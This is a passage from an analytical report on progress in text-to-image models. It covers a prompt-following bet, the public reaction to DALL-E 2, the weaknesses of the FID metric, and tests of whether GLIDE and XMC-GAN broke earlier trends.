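| Pictures from | Model | Judge | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Basketball | Total |
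|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Sep 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Sep 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | no | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Dec 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Jun 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

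In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but still disputed the argument. He wrote that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. A few weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, he had asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut, and all four pictures were wrong.

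Training on the famous prompts probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, though. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) retested 17 much less famous prompts that he and Marcus had first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022. Given three attempts at each, with feedback in between, ChatGPT failed on 11 in November 2024 and on only four in July 2025. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 had even produced a picture of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle (Willison, 2026).

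So Vitor was too pessimistic, and Alexander's original guess of a few months was too optimistic by about two years. Five prompts are a very coarse measure, but under strict grading they show that models' ability to follow complicated instructions developed over three years, with no leap in 2022.

### From launch to craze

The public reaction was much more sudden. It also followed a different timetable from the technical results.

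| Date | Technical result | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | GLIDE sets a zero-shot FID record | little |
| Apr 2022 | DALL-E 2 roughly ties with GLIDE on photorealism | headlines from the first day |
| May 2022 | Imagen beats both in Google's tests | excitement and argument online, no public access |
| Jul 2022 | – | crude Craiyon pictures flood social media |
| Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion's weights come out | a Midjourney picture wins a prize at the Colorado State Fair |
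| Sep 2022 | – | OpenAI opens DALL-E 2 to everyone |

In early June, Boing Boing's *DALL-E is very good at designing stained glass windows* (2022) called DALL-E and Midjourney the image generators "du jour" and complained that most people used them for weird or horrific pictures. More than 1.5 million people tested DALL-E 2 before it opened to the public, according to *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, a review of 2022 by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Adobe, Getty Images and Shutterstock built image generators into their products. Lensa, an app that turned selfies into artistic portraits, topped the app-store charts, and many users, particularly women, complained that it sexualised them.

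Artists had more to lose, and many boycotted ArtStation, a site where they show their work, after it introduced text-to-image features. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in October that most art sites had decided to ban generated pictures, either to remain places for human artists or because there were too many pictures to moderate. Some artists urged others to give up the tools altogether, though one writer who discussed the idea admitted that the tools were too much fun to stop using.

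### Why GLIDE didn't cause the sensation

Access is one obvious difference that may explain why DALL-E 2 amazed people when GLIDE, which raters found about as photorealistic, had not. OpenAI had released only a small, filtered version of GLIDE. *Synthetic Images Everywhere* credits friendly interfaces and open models for much of the boom, and the craze for Craiyon, the new name of DALL-E mini, supports this. Its pictures were clearly below the state of the art, but anyone could use it for free. Imagen had better ratings than DALL-E 2 but no public version, and *Boing Boing* coverage from less than two weeks after its release didn't mention it.

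Publicity, however, probably mattered more than access for the first headlines, because journalists wrote them on launch day, when hardly anyone could use DALL-E 2. The AI researcher Matt White told VentureBeat that OpenAI had won attention for the first DALL-E by promoting it to the general public as well as to researchers.

Usefulness may also have jumped while quality rose steadily. Someone who needs an illustration can't use one that is almost good enough, and if many people have similar minimum standards, a modest improvement can meet most of their needs at once. Ramesh said he was surprised that DALL-E 2 was already starting to be useful. Marcus and colleagues thought an amateur could get something close enough with very little effort, while a commercial artist might not get exactly what a client wanted. But nobody measured how many of GLIDE's pictures would have met the same standards.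 And Craiyon's success suggests that people who just wanted to amuse their friends had low standards.

The evidence for size and style is stronger. DALL-E 2's pictures were much larger than GLIDE's, and OpenAI had trained the public version on attractive pictures. Raters had compared the two models on captions for everyday photographs, whereas Marcus and colleagues were struck by DALL-E 2's light-hearted cartoons, peaceful impressionist paintings and disturbing noir photographs. Beauty and realism also don't always go together. In the HEIM ratings, DALL-E mini came close to DALL-E 2 on aesthetics but not on photorealism. *Coarse is Better*, whose writer spent weeks in awe of DALL-E, describes newer models as much better at making images and far worse at making art.

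People also saw mostly the good pictures, since users could choose to post only their best. This selection must have made DALL-E 2 look better than it was. The same was true of GLIDE, whose paper opened with selected samples, but more people were selecting and posting pictures from DALL-E 2.

Lack of exposure is also a plausible explanation for the shock, though nobody seems to have asked users in 2022 what they had seen before. Irpan was struck by how quickly people came to treat image generation as normal, as one would expect if much of the shock came from catching up on earlier progress.

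This explanation doesn't fit Irpan, who was not new to the field and still called the jump "pretty discontinuous" (spelling corrected). Mitchell and Ramesh also knew the earlier work. The public may have noticed something real that the scores didn't measure. The ratings didn't cover artistic styles or the public version of DALL-E 2, among other things, and raters who were asked about variety clearly preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE.

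But the specialists were mostly describing an earlier change. Irpan named classifier-free guidance as the key piece, and Mitchell named diffusion. GLIDE had combined the two by December 2021, and the astonishment at guidance that Ramesh described came during his team's work on that model. The improvement had also shown up in the usual scores, since GLIDE had set an FID record. In April, the public was probably reacting to a real improvement that was at least four months old, in pictures that were now larger, more varied and much easier to come across.

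## What FID hid and what it exaggerated

The published FID score of Google's Parti is modestly better than that of XMC-GAN, which appeared more than a year earlier. XMC-GAN scored 9.33 after training on MS-COCO, and Parti scored 7.23 zero-shot. But when people compared the two models' pictures for 1,000 MS-COCO captions, they preferred Parti's for realism 91.7% of the time and for matching the caption 90.5% of the time.

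As in the first DALL-E's test, majority votes and the selection of Parti's best pictures inflate those percentages. If raters chose independently, each would need only a 77% chance of picking Parti to produce the 91.7%. That is still a strong preference for an FID gap of 2.1 points.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing a zero-shot score with a COCO-trained one. After further training on MS-COCO, Parti scored 3.22, about a third of XMC-GAN's figure. Mixing the two kinds of score can even reverse the ranking. On Localized Narratives, which pairs MS-COCO pictures with captions about four times as long as the originals, XMC-GAN scored 14.12 after training on the dataset and Parti scored 15.97 without it. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* still describes Parti's pictures as much better, and calls the result a "cautionary tale" about relying on FID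 alone.

In the same tests, raters also compared Parti's pictures with real photographs that the researchers had retrieved from its training data. The raters judged the photographs more realistic in 54.8% of the comparisons, although the photographs' FID was far worse, at 17.97. Even real photographs get a bad FID if, as a set, they don't resemble MS-COCO.

### Features learned from ImageNet

Inception, the network behind FID, was trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, so its training did little to preserve information that didn't help with classification. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) examines whether this explains why FID and human judgement disagree.

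*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) traced which parts of an image affect FID most. In FFHQ portraits these parts were typically outside the face, and in bedroom images they were usually a single object. The network used to compute FID responds most to whatever supports its top ImageNet prediction, and ImageNet has no category for faces.

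The team then generated pictures with 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms or FFHQ faces, and paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether each picture was real or generated. The participants gave 207,000 answers. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they tied with GANs. Yet GANs often had the better FID. None of the 17 automatic metrics the team tested tracked human judgement closely.

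Stein and colleagues also compared how varied the models' pictures were, which participants could not judge because they saw only one at a time. The diffusion models' variety was closer to that of the real data, so variety did not justify the GANs' better FID scores. When Stein and colleagues kept the FID formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels, the scores agreed with the human judgements.

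So the ImageNet scores of 2021 probably understated how much diffusion models had improved on GANs. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study tested models available in 2023, none of which took captions.

### Different pictures with the same statistics

FID compares only averages and covariances, which fully describe a cloud of points only if it is Gaussian. In the earlier one-number example, the real images average 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose a generator makes only two pictures, one at 7 and one at 13, equally often. Its pictures also average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so its FID is 0, the best possible score.

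Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, simulated this with points on a plane. They pulled four overlapping Gaussians apart while keeping the overall average and covariance fixed, and the calculated distance stayed at 0. They also ran three statistical tests on Inception's numbers for 30,000 MS-COCO photographs, and all three firmly rejected the assumption that the numbers follow a Gaussian. With that many photographs, such tests can detect departures too small to matter, so the results alone don't show that the published scores were far off.

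They found a serious error in an experiment with Muse, a Google model that refines a picture over repeated passes. They compared the full model, which makes 24 passes on the basic picture and 8 while enlarging it, with a version stopped after 20 and 3. Three raters judged each pair of pictures, for 1,633 prompts. KID is another metric based on Inception, and CMMD is the team's proposed replacement for FID. Lower is better for all three metrics.

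| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID rated the worse pictures as better. It did so again when the team replaced about a fifth of the tokens in Muse's pictures with random ones. The damage was obvious, but the FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. Heusel and colleagues had found that FID does get worse with simple noise and blur, so it fails only on some kinds of damage.

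KID doesn't assume a Gaussian, but it also ranked the models wrongly. Stein and colleagues kept the Gaussian assumption and fixed the ranking by changing the network. These results suggest that Inception's features are a bigger problem than FID's formula.

CMMD changes both. It takes its features from CLIP and compares the two sets of pictures with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

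Here $x$ and $x'$ are random real pictures, $y$ and $y'$ are random generated ones, and $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If both sets have the same distribution, pictures are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the total is 0. For the generator that makes only two pictures, with $\sigma = 3$, the average similarity is 0.577 among real pictures, 0.568 among generated ones and 0.551 between real and generated ones. The total is about 0.04, so this measure detects a difference that FID misses.

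The Muse test shows that FID can fail badly, but not how often. Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one of which they had deliberately degraded, and the raters judged images made from prompts other than the MS-COCO captions used to compute the scores. CMMD also inherits CLIP's weaknesses, such as poor counting, and may give overly favorable scores to systems that used CLIP in training, as LAFITE and DALL-E 2 did. Stein and colleagues tested CLIP's features too and preferred DINOv2's, because CLIP's mostly represent the few main objects in a picture.

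### Sample size and cropping

The covariance matrix of Inception's features has about 4.2 million entries, and a small sample estimates them poorly. The errors raise the FID score rather than cancel out, because a distance can't fall below zero. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 pictures for a reliable FID for Stable Diffusion. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that on ImageNet, FID clearly separated generated pictures from real ones only with more than 2,000 samples. The bias also varies from model to model, so changing the sample size can change their ranking.

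Most of the large text-to-image models were scored on 30,000 generated pictures, which limits this problem, but the set of real photographs varied. When Nichol and colleagues removed the 21% of MS-COCO validation images that resembled GLIDE's training data, its FID rose from 12.24 to 12.89. They thought having fewer real images could explain most of the rise. For DALL-E 2, the same kind of filtering raised the score from 10.39 to 10.87. Differences of half a point between papers may therefore mean nothing, and Parti's claimed record was only 0.04 better than Imagen's score.

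Researchers also have to make the MS-COCO photographs square. Most text-to-image GAN researchers squeezed the whole photograph, which makes everything in a 640 by 480 pixel image a quarter narrower, whereas OpenAI kept only the central square for DALL-E and GLIDE. The switch to cropping came just as zero-shot scores replaced COCO-trained ones, so many of the older and newer scores compare generated images with differently prepared photographs. Routine resizing and compression can change FID significantly, according to earlier work that Jayasumana and colleagues cite, but it is unclear how much the cropping shifted these scores.

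### Captions and the real-image floor

FID doesn't take captions into account, so Google's researchers also tested how well Parti's pictures matched their prompts. They had another network caption each picture, then compared that caption with the original prompt using CIDEr, a standard score for such agreement. MS-COCO photographs scored 108.3 against their own captions, and Parti's pictures scored 83.9. Random training photographs scored 4.8, although their FID of 2.47 was better than any generator's.

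That 2.47 also serves as a floor. *Make-A-Scene* introduced the comparison between MS-COCO's training and validation photographs as a loose practical lower bound, because scores were becoming so small that it was unclear how much further they could fall. Imagen's score was 30% lower than DALL-E 2's, but its distance from the floor was 39% smaller, at 4.80 compared with 7.92. Percentages of the raw score therefore somewhat understate late improvements.

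Reaching the FID floor wouldn't prove that a model's pictures look real, as the ImageNet generators trained on FID itself show. Parti came within 0.75 points of the MS-COCO floor after extra training, but raters judged only the zero-shot version.

### Guidance settings that users didn't see

A diffusion model's FID depends on the guidance scale, and researchers usually report the FID from a scale chosen to give a low score. In these papers, a scale of 1 means no guidance.

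| Model | Guidance scale for the published FID |
|---|---|
| GLIDE | 1.5 |
| DALL-E 2 | 1.25 |
| Imagen | 1.35 |
| Parti | 1.2 |

Imagen's figure is for the model that generates the initial image, and DALL-E 2's is for its decoder. *Re-Imagen* (2022), which describes a version of Imagen that retrieves related images, also reports a scale of 1.25 for its MS-COCO scores.

People preferred much stronger guidance than the scale of 1.5 that gave GLIDE its best FID. Stronger guidance reduces variety, which makes FID worse. In the earlier example of a single pixel from a golden retriever, raising the scale from 1.5 to 3.0 moves the estimate from 0.70 to 0.925, so the two scales produce quite different pictures. In Nichol and colleagues' tests with human raters, guidance at 3.0 raised GLIDE's Elo rating for photorealism from −88.6 to 82.7 and its rating for matching captions from −106.2 to 110.9.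 Those gaps imply that raters would choose the guided picture about 73% of the time for realism and 78% for the caption.

FID rightly penalizes lost variety, which matters to someone who wants several different pictures. But the published FID scores reflect a compromise between variety and image quality that users rarely saw, and they miss much of how guidance improved individual pictures.

This also affects the comparison between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Ramesh and colleagues measured both models over a range of guidance scales and found that stronger guidance hurt GLIDE's FID much more than DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 2's published FID was 15% better with each model at a setting that suited FID, and its advantage would have been larger at the stronger settings that people liked. For the human comparison, the team chose both models' settings separately, using a program trained on 15,000 earlier comparisons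 to predict which picture people would prefer. DALL-E 2's clear lead on variety in that comparison fits the FID results at strong guidance.

### A ranking of six models

Xu and colleagues, who developed the ImageReward score, compared FID with people's preferences. They took 100 prompts from real users and had each of six models make ten pictures per prompt. For each prompt, they picked each model's best picture and ranked the six themselves. The FID scores come from 30,000 MS-COCO captions.

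| Model | Rank by people | Rank by FID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 5 | 20.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 4 | 18.8 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 3 | 18.4 |
| CogView2 | 6 | 6 | 26.2 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only six models, one can change this figure a lot, and leaving out Openjourney would raise it to 0.4. DALL-E 2's two ranks also describe different versions of the model, because its score comes from OpenAI's paper, while people judged pictures from its public service.

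The choice of prompts accounts for some of the disagreement. ImageReward, which learned from about 137,000 human comparisons, matched the human ranking exactly on users' prompts, but its correlation fell to 0.77 on MS-COCO captions. That drop is far too small to explain a correlation of 0.09. The perfect match is also less impressive because the same team built the metric and ranked the pictures. On individual pairs of pictures, ImageReward agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as two of the team's annotators agreed with each other, while CLIP agreed with people 55% of the time.

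### Where FID still works

FID does much better when researchers change only the size of a model. They trained four versions of Parti on the same data, with the same picture compressor and the same method of choosing among candidates:

| Parameters | Zero-shot FID |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The training loss improved in the same order. Raters also preferred the largest model to the 3-billion-parameter one, by 56.8% to 43.2% for realism and 62.7% to 37.3% for matching the prompt. The versions in such a comparison share the same training data, cropping and sample size, so faults that depend on these largely cancel out.

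FID comparisons can mislead even within a model family if the sampling changes. Both Muse versions in the failed test used the same trained network. The ImageNet experiments in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, from November 2026, show the problem on a smaller scale. Repeating a measurement with new random noise hardly changed the FID (the standard deviation was at most 0.03). But switching to another method of removing the noise changed the scores of two variants from 2.15 and 2.08 to 2.09 and 2.12, which reversed their order.

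FID is also fairly reliable when the gap between scores is huge. In Xu and colleagues' ranking, CogView2 came last with human raters and on FID by a wide margin. The models of 2022 were also clearly better than StackGAN, which scored 74.05. FID is less reliable when very different systems are only a few points apart.

### Hidden progress and false jumps

Some of these faults would hide a real break in the trend, and others would create a false one.

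| Fault | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Features learned from ImageNet | hides diffusion models' gains in realism over GANs |
| Captions ignored | hides gains in prompt fidelity |
| Guidance set for the best FID | hides much of what guidance did for single pictures |
| Real-image floor | makes late gains look smaller |
| Training data that resembles MS-COCO | can create a false jump |
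| Change from squeezing to cropping | can create or hide a jump between older and newer scores |
| Sample size | creates small false differences |
| Gaussian assumption | could work either way |

Most of the FID faults that bias comparisons in one direction made the progress of late 2021 and 2022 look smaller than it was. GLIDE's large improvement over DALL-E probably didn't come from differences in training data or cropping, since both models used the same dataset and OpenAI cropped the photographs in the same way. People also preferred GLIDE's pictures, by 84% to 16% for realism when the best ones weren't selected beforehand.

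FID may still have exaggerated that step. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers, like the one FID uses, rely more on texture than on shape, and DALL-E's compressor blurred fine texture. That would have made DALL-E's score too poor and the next improvement look larger than it was. The effect is hard to measure because people disliked the blur too.

XMC-GAN is the better candidate for a jump that FID exaggerated. Its score of 9.33 was less than half the previous score for a COCO-trained model, and raters confirmed that it beat earlier GANs. But its images were far worse than Parti's, even though Parti's score of 7.23 was only slightly better. XMC-GAN's training also used an image classifier, which may have improved its FID, because FID is calculated from another classifier's features.

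### Replacements in 2026

Training data still has a strong influence on MS-COCO scores. The two text-to-image models in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* have 218 million and 554 million parameters and score 19.34 and 18.74. Parti's 350-million-parameter version had reached 14.10 four years earlier. The 2026 paper partly attributes its high scores to its long training captions and stylised pictures. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training the same model on shorter captions and ordinary photographs.

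The paper reports FID only in an appendix. Its main measures are GenEval (553 prompts), DPG-Bench (1,065) and GenAI-Bench (1,600), which test how well pictures match prompts. GenEval separates the two models more clearly than FID does. The larger model scores 12% higher on GenEval (0.527 against 0.471), but its FID is only 3% better.

Scores on these tests also depend on training data. Brief extra training on about 59,000 examples raised the larger model's GenEval score from 0.527 to 0.878. Its DPG-Bench score rose only from 0.794 to 0.848, and its GenAI-Bench score only from 0.685 to 0.748. The extra examples probably suited GenEval's prompts unusually well, so much of the 67% gain on GenEval may not carry over to users' requests.

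## Testing the jump against earlier and later trends

AI Impacts calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new record represents, then subtracts the time that passed. Its 38 historical trends don't include image generation. Specialists such as Irpan and Clune disagreed about how sudden the jump was, but they gave impressions rather than measurements. The figures in years below are this report's own calculations from published scores.

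If the best FID falls from $f_1$ to $f_2$ after a gap of $g$ years, the discontinuity is

$$D_{\text{linear}} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r} - g \qquad\text{or}\qquad D_{\text{exponential}} = \frac{\ln(f_1/f_2)}{k} - g$$

where $r$ is the number of points the score used to fall per year, and $k$ is the yearly fall in its logarithm. A constant $k$ means that the score falls by the same percentage every year. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential version when the shape of a trend is ambiguous. With so few data points it nearly always is, so both versions appear here. Dates are to the nearest month.

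### XMC-GAN's lead among COCO-trained models

By the commonly cited figures, AttnGAN scored 35.49 in November 2017 and DF-GAN scored 21.42 in August 2020, a fall of 14.07 points in 2.75 years, or 5.12 points a year. XMC-GAN scored 9.33 five months later, a further fall of 12.09 points. At the earlier rate, that fall would have taken 2.4 years instead of five months, so XMC-GAN was 1.9 years ahead of a linear trend. It was 4.1 years ahead of an exponential trend.

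However, 21.42 is probably the wrong score for August 2020. In the first version of their paper, Tao and colleagues gave DF-GAN's FID as 28.92. The lower score comes from a later revision, after they had changed the network. One change was to attach random noise to each caption's vector and redraw any extreme values, which cut the FID on bird images from 18.84 to 14.81. AI Impacts' method uses the best result known at each date, so the score for August 2020 should probably be 28.92.

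The correction makes a big difference. With a score of 28.92, the earlier rate was 2.39 points a year, so XMC-GAN's gain of 19.59 points equals 8.2 years of progress at that rate. The table shows how far ahead XMC-GAN is with different scores for the earlier GANs.

| Scores used for the earlier trend | Years ahead, linear | Years ahead, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN 35.49, DF-GAN 21.42 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
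| AttnGAN 35.49, DF-GAN 28.92 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| AttnGAN 35.2, DF-GAN 26.5 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| StackGAN 74.05, DF-GAN 21.42 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The third row uses OpenAI's measurements of the two GANs, which Ding and colleagues read off the charts in the DALL-E paper. The last row starts the trend a year earlier, with StackGAN, whose poor score makes progress over the whole period look fast.

Only one of the eight results passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that result uses the scores that best fit the dates. Those scores also form the steadiest trend, with the FID falling by 8% in the 17 months from AttnGAN to DM-GAN and by 11% in the next 16 months. However, DM-GAN's published scores range from 26.5 to 32.64, which is too wide a range to call the trend well established. XMC-GAN may therefore have been a moderate discontinuity, but not a robust one.

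Semantic object accuracy, another metric, also supports a smaller jump. It uses an object detector to check whether the things a caption mentions appear in the picture. *LAFITE* lists average scores across object types of 25.88 for AttnGAN, 33.44 for DM-GAN and 50.94 for XMC-GAN. At the earlier rate of 5.3 points a year, XMC-GAN's gain would have taken 3.3 years. It arrived 21 months after DM-GAN, so it was about a year and a half ahead of the trend. This evidence is useful because FID ignores captions, and XMC-GAN stands out on both measures.

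Later models don't stand out as much. In November 2021, LAFITE was half a year behind an exponential trend that starts with AttnGAN and includes XMC-GAN. Make-A-Scene was slightly behind the same trend in March 2022. Parti was about two years ahead of it in June 2022, when it reached 3.22 after extra training on MS-COCO. So the two biggest steps in this record came from a GAN and an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model.

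### GLIDE's lead in the zero-shot record

The zero-shot record begins with the first DALL-E in February 2021. Nichol and colleagues give its FID as about 28. LAFITE reached 26.94 in November, so the record had fallen by 1.06 points in nine months, or 1.41 a year. GLIDE lowered it to 12.24 a month later. At the earlier rate, that drop of 14.70 points would have taken 10.4 years, so GLIDE was 10.3 years ahead of trend.

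This just passes the threshold, but the result depends heavily on a half-point difference in DALL-E's score. The LAFITE paper lists DALL-E at 27.50 instead of 28. With that score, the record had fallen by only 0.56 points before GLIDE, and GLIDE's lead roughly doubles.

| FID for the first DALL-E | GLIDE's lead, linear | GLIDE's lead, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| about 28 | 10 years | 15 years |
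| 27.50 | 20 years | 29 years |
| 17.89 | no earlier trend | no earlier trend |

If DALL-E scored 17.89, as Saharia and colleagues list it, then LAFITE's 26.94 was never a record. GLIDE would then have only one earlier record for comparison, but AI Impacts requires two.

A trend that changes this much when a score is rounded can't support a claim about decades. DALL-E and LAFITE were only nine months apart, and CogView's 27.1 in between adds little because all three scores are almost the same. AI Impacts also leaves out a result when it expects earlier data to be missing, because an apparent jump would then be uninformative. This criterion fits GLIDE well, since researchers had generally not tested the earlier GANs zero-shot.

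The record may not have been flat in 2021, but the evidence for a gain looks unreliable. In LAFITE's comparison, CogView's FID on slightly blurred pictures was 19.4, against 28.0 for DALL-E three months earlier. Strong blurring raised DALL-E's FID from 27.5 to 85.0 and also raised the scores of the GANs that OpenAI tested, but it lowered CogView's from 27.1 to 23.6 and LAFITE's from 26.94 to 14.79. The groups probably blurred or compared the pictures in different ways, so CogView's lead over DALL-E on blurred pictures may not be real.

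The models that came after GLIDE stayed close to the trend. Against an exponential trend from DALL-E's 27.50 to the latest record, Make-A-Scene was about three months behind, DALL-E 2 was one month ahead, and Imagen was four months ahead. Parti improved on Imagen by 0.04 points and was a month behind the trend.

Even if the trend starts with GLIDE, which leaves out GLIDE's own leap, DALL-E 2 is only 11 months ahead of it and Imagen about eight. So whatever GLIDE's true lead was, the scores of these two spring 2022 systems were far less than ten years ahead of the trend.

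### Where the 17.89 came from

Published work gives two very different FID scores for the first DALL-E. *CogView2*, LAFITE's developers, and Ding and colleagues all use 27.5, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of models that combine text and pictures, reproduces a table from the Parti paper that gives about 28. Saharia and colleagues' table lists 17.89, which *A Novel Sampling Scheme for Text- and Image-Conditional Image Synthesis* (2022) repeats.

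The disagreement was possible because Ramesh and colleagues published DALL-E's FID only as a point on a chart. They wrote that it was within 2 points of the best earlier system they tested. Ding and colleagues read the best earlier GANs' score on the same chart as 26.5. A DALL-E score of 27.5 fits that description. A score of 17.89 would have beaten those GANs by more than 8 points, which Ramesh and colleagues would surely have mentioned.

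The same chart gives DALL-E's Inception Score, which Ding and colleagues read as 17.9. *CogView2* (2022) lists the same pair of numbers, an FID of 27.5 and an Inception Score of 17.9. Since 17.89 rounds to 17.9, someone most likely copied the Inception Score into a column of FIDs. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but 17.89 is very probably wrong as an FID.

The error matters because the Imagen paper is a convenient place to find the whole record. In its table of zero-shot results, DALL-E scores 17.89 and GLIDE 12.24, a fall of only 32%, and LAFITE, which came between them, looks like a step backwards. With DALL-E's correct score of 27.50, the fall to GLIDE is 55%.

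### Comparing GLIDE with the longer GAN record

A better estimate of GLIDE's lead needs a longer baseline. AI Impacts had a similar problem with the *Great Eastern*. It had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used one for Royal Navy ships to put a limit on how fast the overall trend could have been rising. The record for COCO-trained models can be used similarly here, but only after a rough conversion.

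Four models have both a zero-shot score and a score after training on MS-COCO. The ratio between the two suggests what GLIDE might have scored with such training.

| Model | Zero-shot FID | COCO-trained FID | Ratio | GLIDE's implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 26.94 | 8.12 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Parti | 7.23 | 3.22 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Make-A-Scene | 11.84 | 7.55 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| CogView2 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

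From AttnGAN to LAFITE, the record FID for models trained on COCO fell by an average of 31% a year over four years. If GLIDE's FID is adjusted by LAFITE's ratio, GLIDE is about 2.1 years ahead of that trend. With Parti's ratio, it is one year ahead. With Make-A-Scene's, it is almost exactly on trend, and with CogView2's, it would not have set a record.

This range of zero to about two years is more believable than 10 to 29 years, but still rough. The trend includes XMC-GAN's leap, which makes any later step look smaller. Extra training on MS-COCO can also improve a model's FID without improving its pictures. CogView2 reports that such training lowered the model's FID from 24.0 to 17.5 but worsened image quality in human evaluation.

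### Guided diffusion on ImageNet

ImageNet has a separate record for each picture size, and the results are mixed. At 128 pixels, the record fell from 27.62 in early 2018 to LOGAN's 3.36 in December 2019. Guided diffusion lowered it to 2.97 in May 2021. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken a month or less on either a linear or an exponential trend, but it took 17 months. Guided diffusion was therefore about 1.3 years behind the exponential trend and 1.4 years behind the linear one.

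At 64 pixels, diffusion looks better. BigGAN-deep scored 4.06, Improved DDPM scored 2.92 in February 2021, and Dhariwal and Nichol's next model scored 2.07 three months later. If BigGAN-deep's score is dated to early 2019, when its design appeared, that last model was 1.2 years ahead of a linear trend and 1.8 years ahead of an exponential one. That date favors the GAN, though, because Dhariwal and Nichol had to train the 64-pixel BigGAN-deep themselves.

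At 256 and 512 pixels, BigGAN-deep was the only earlier record in this series, so the method can't show whether the jump broke the trend. The 43% improvement at 256 pixels took more than two years, but it would have taken about six months at the pace at which the 128-pixel record improved in 2018 and 2019.

The early ImageNet record also shows that a big improvement can look ordinary when compared with a short, fast trend. BigGAN-deep's FID at 128 pixels was 69% below SAGAN's. But SAGAN had improved on SNGAN-projection by 32% in about three months, and if that pace counts as the trend, BigGAN-deep did no better than the trend predicted. Progress fell behind that pace within two years.

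### Human votes as a chess rating

Win rates from separate tests don't share a scale, but Elo ratings can put them on one. If raters prefer one model over another with probability $p$, the difference between the two ratings is

$$\Delta = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, OpenAI's raters preferred GLIDE to the first DALL-E for realism 87% of the time. The odds are 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that is 330 points. The table shows the same conversion for the three tests that link DF-GAN to DALL-E 2, all of which used MS-COCO captions.

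| Comparison | Realism | Elo | Caption match | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E over DF-GAN | 90.0% | +382 | 93.3% | +458 |
| GLIDE over DALL-E | 87% | +330 | 69% | +139 |
| DALL-E 2 over GLIDE | 48.9% | −8 | 45.3% | −33 |

When the steps are added up, both models beat DF-GAN for realism, GLIDE by 712 points and DALL-E 2 by 704. Nearly all the gain had happened by December 2021, and the first DALL-E contributed slightly more of it than GLIDE. For caption match, the first DALL-E's step was more than three times as large as GLIDE's.

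DALL-E gained 382 points on realism over DF-GAN in six months, a rate of 763 points a year. GLIDE's further gain of 330 points would have taken about five months at that rate but took ten, so GLIDE was five months behind trend on realism. It was eight months behind on caption match.

Those results depend on an unusually steep trend, and its first step is the least certain. The 90.0% and 93.3% for that step come from majority votes and correspond to only about 75% and 79% for a single independent rater. Using the single-rater figures shrinks the steps to about 190 and 230 points, which puts GLIDE almost exactly on trend for realism and still half a year behind for captions.

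Yet a different test suggests that the larger figure isn't far off. Ding and colleagues had people compare CogView, which closely resembles DALL-E, with three earlier GANs (AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN) and with real photographs that had passed through CogView's compressor. Over 2,950 groups of pictures, people chose CogView's as the best 37.02% of the time, the photographs 59.53% and the three GANs together 3.45%. They therefore chose CogView about 11 times as often as the GANs combined, which implies a lead of more than 400 points over each GAN, assuming that the odds between two models don't depend on what else raters see. CogView had an advantage, however, because its developers picked the best of 60 pictures for each caption.

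The chain also skips XMC-GAN. Raters preferred Parti to XMC-GAN on realism by a margin equivalent to about 210 points, after correcting for majority votes. If Parti's pictures were at least as realistic as GLIDE's, GLIDE led XMC-GAN by at most 210 points. So GLIDE's lead over the best system of the time was probably well below its 330-point lead over DALL-E.

### Why the chain is fragile

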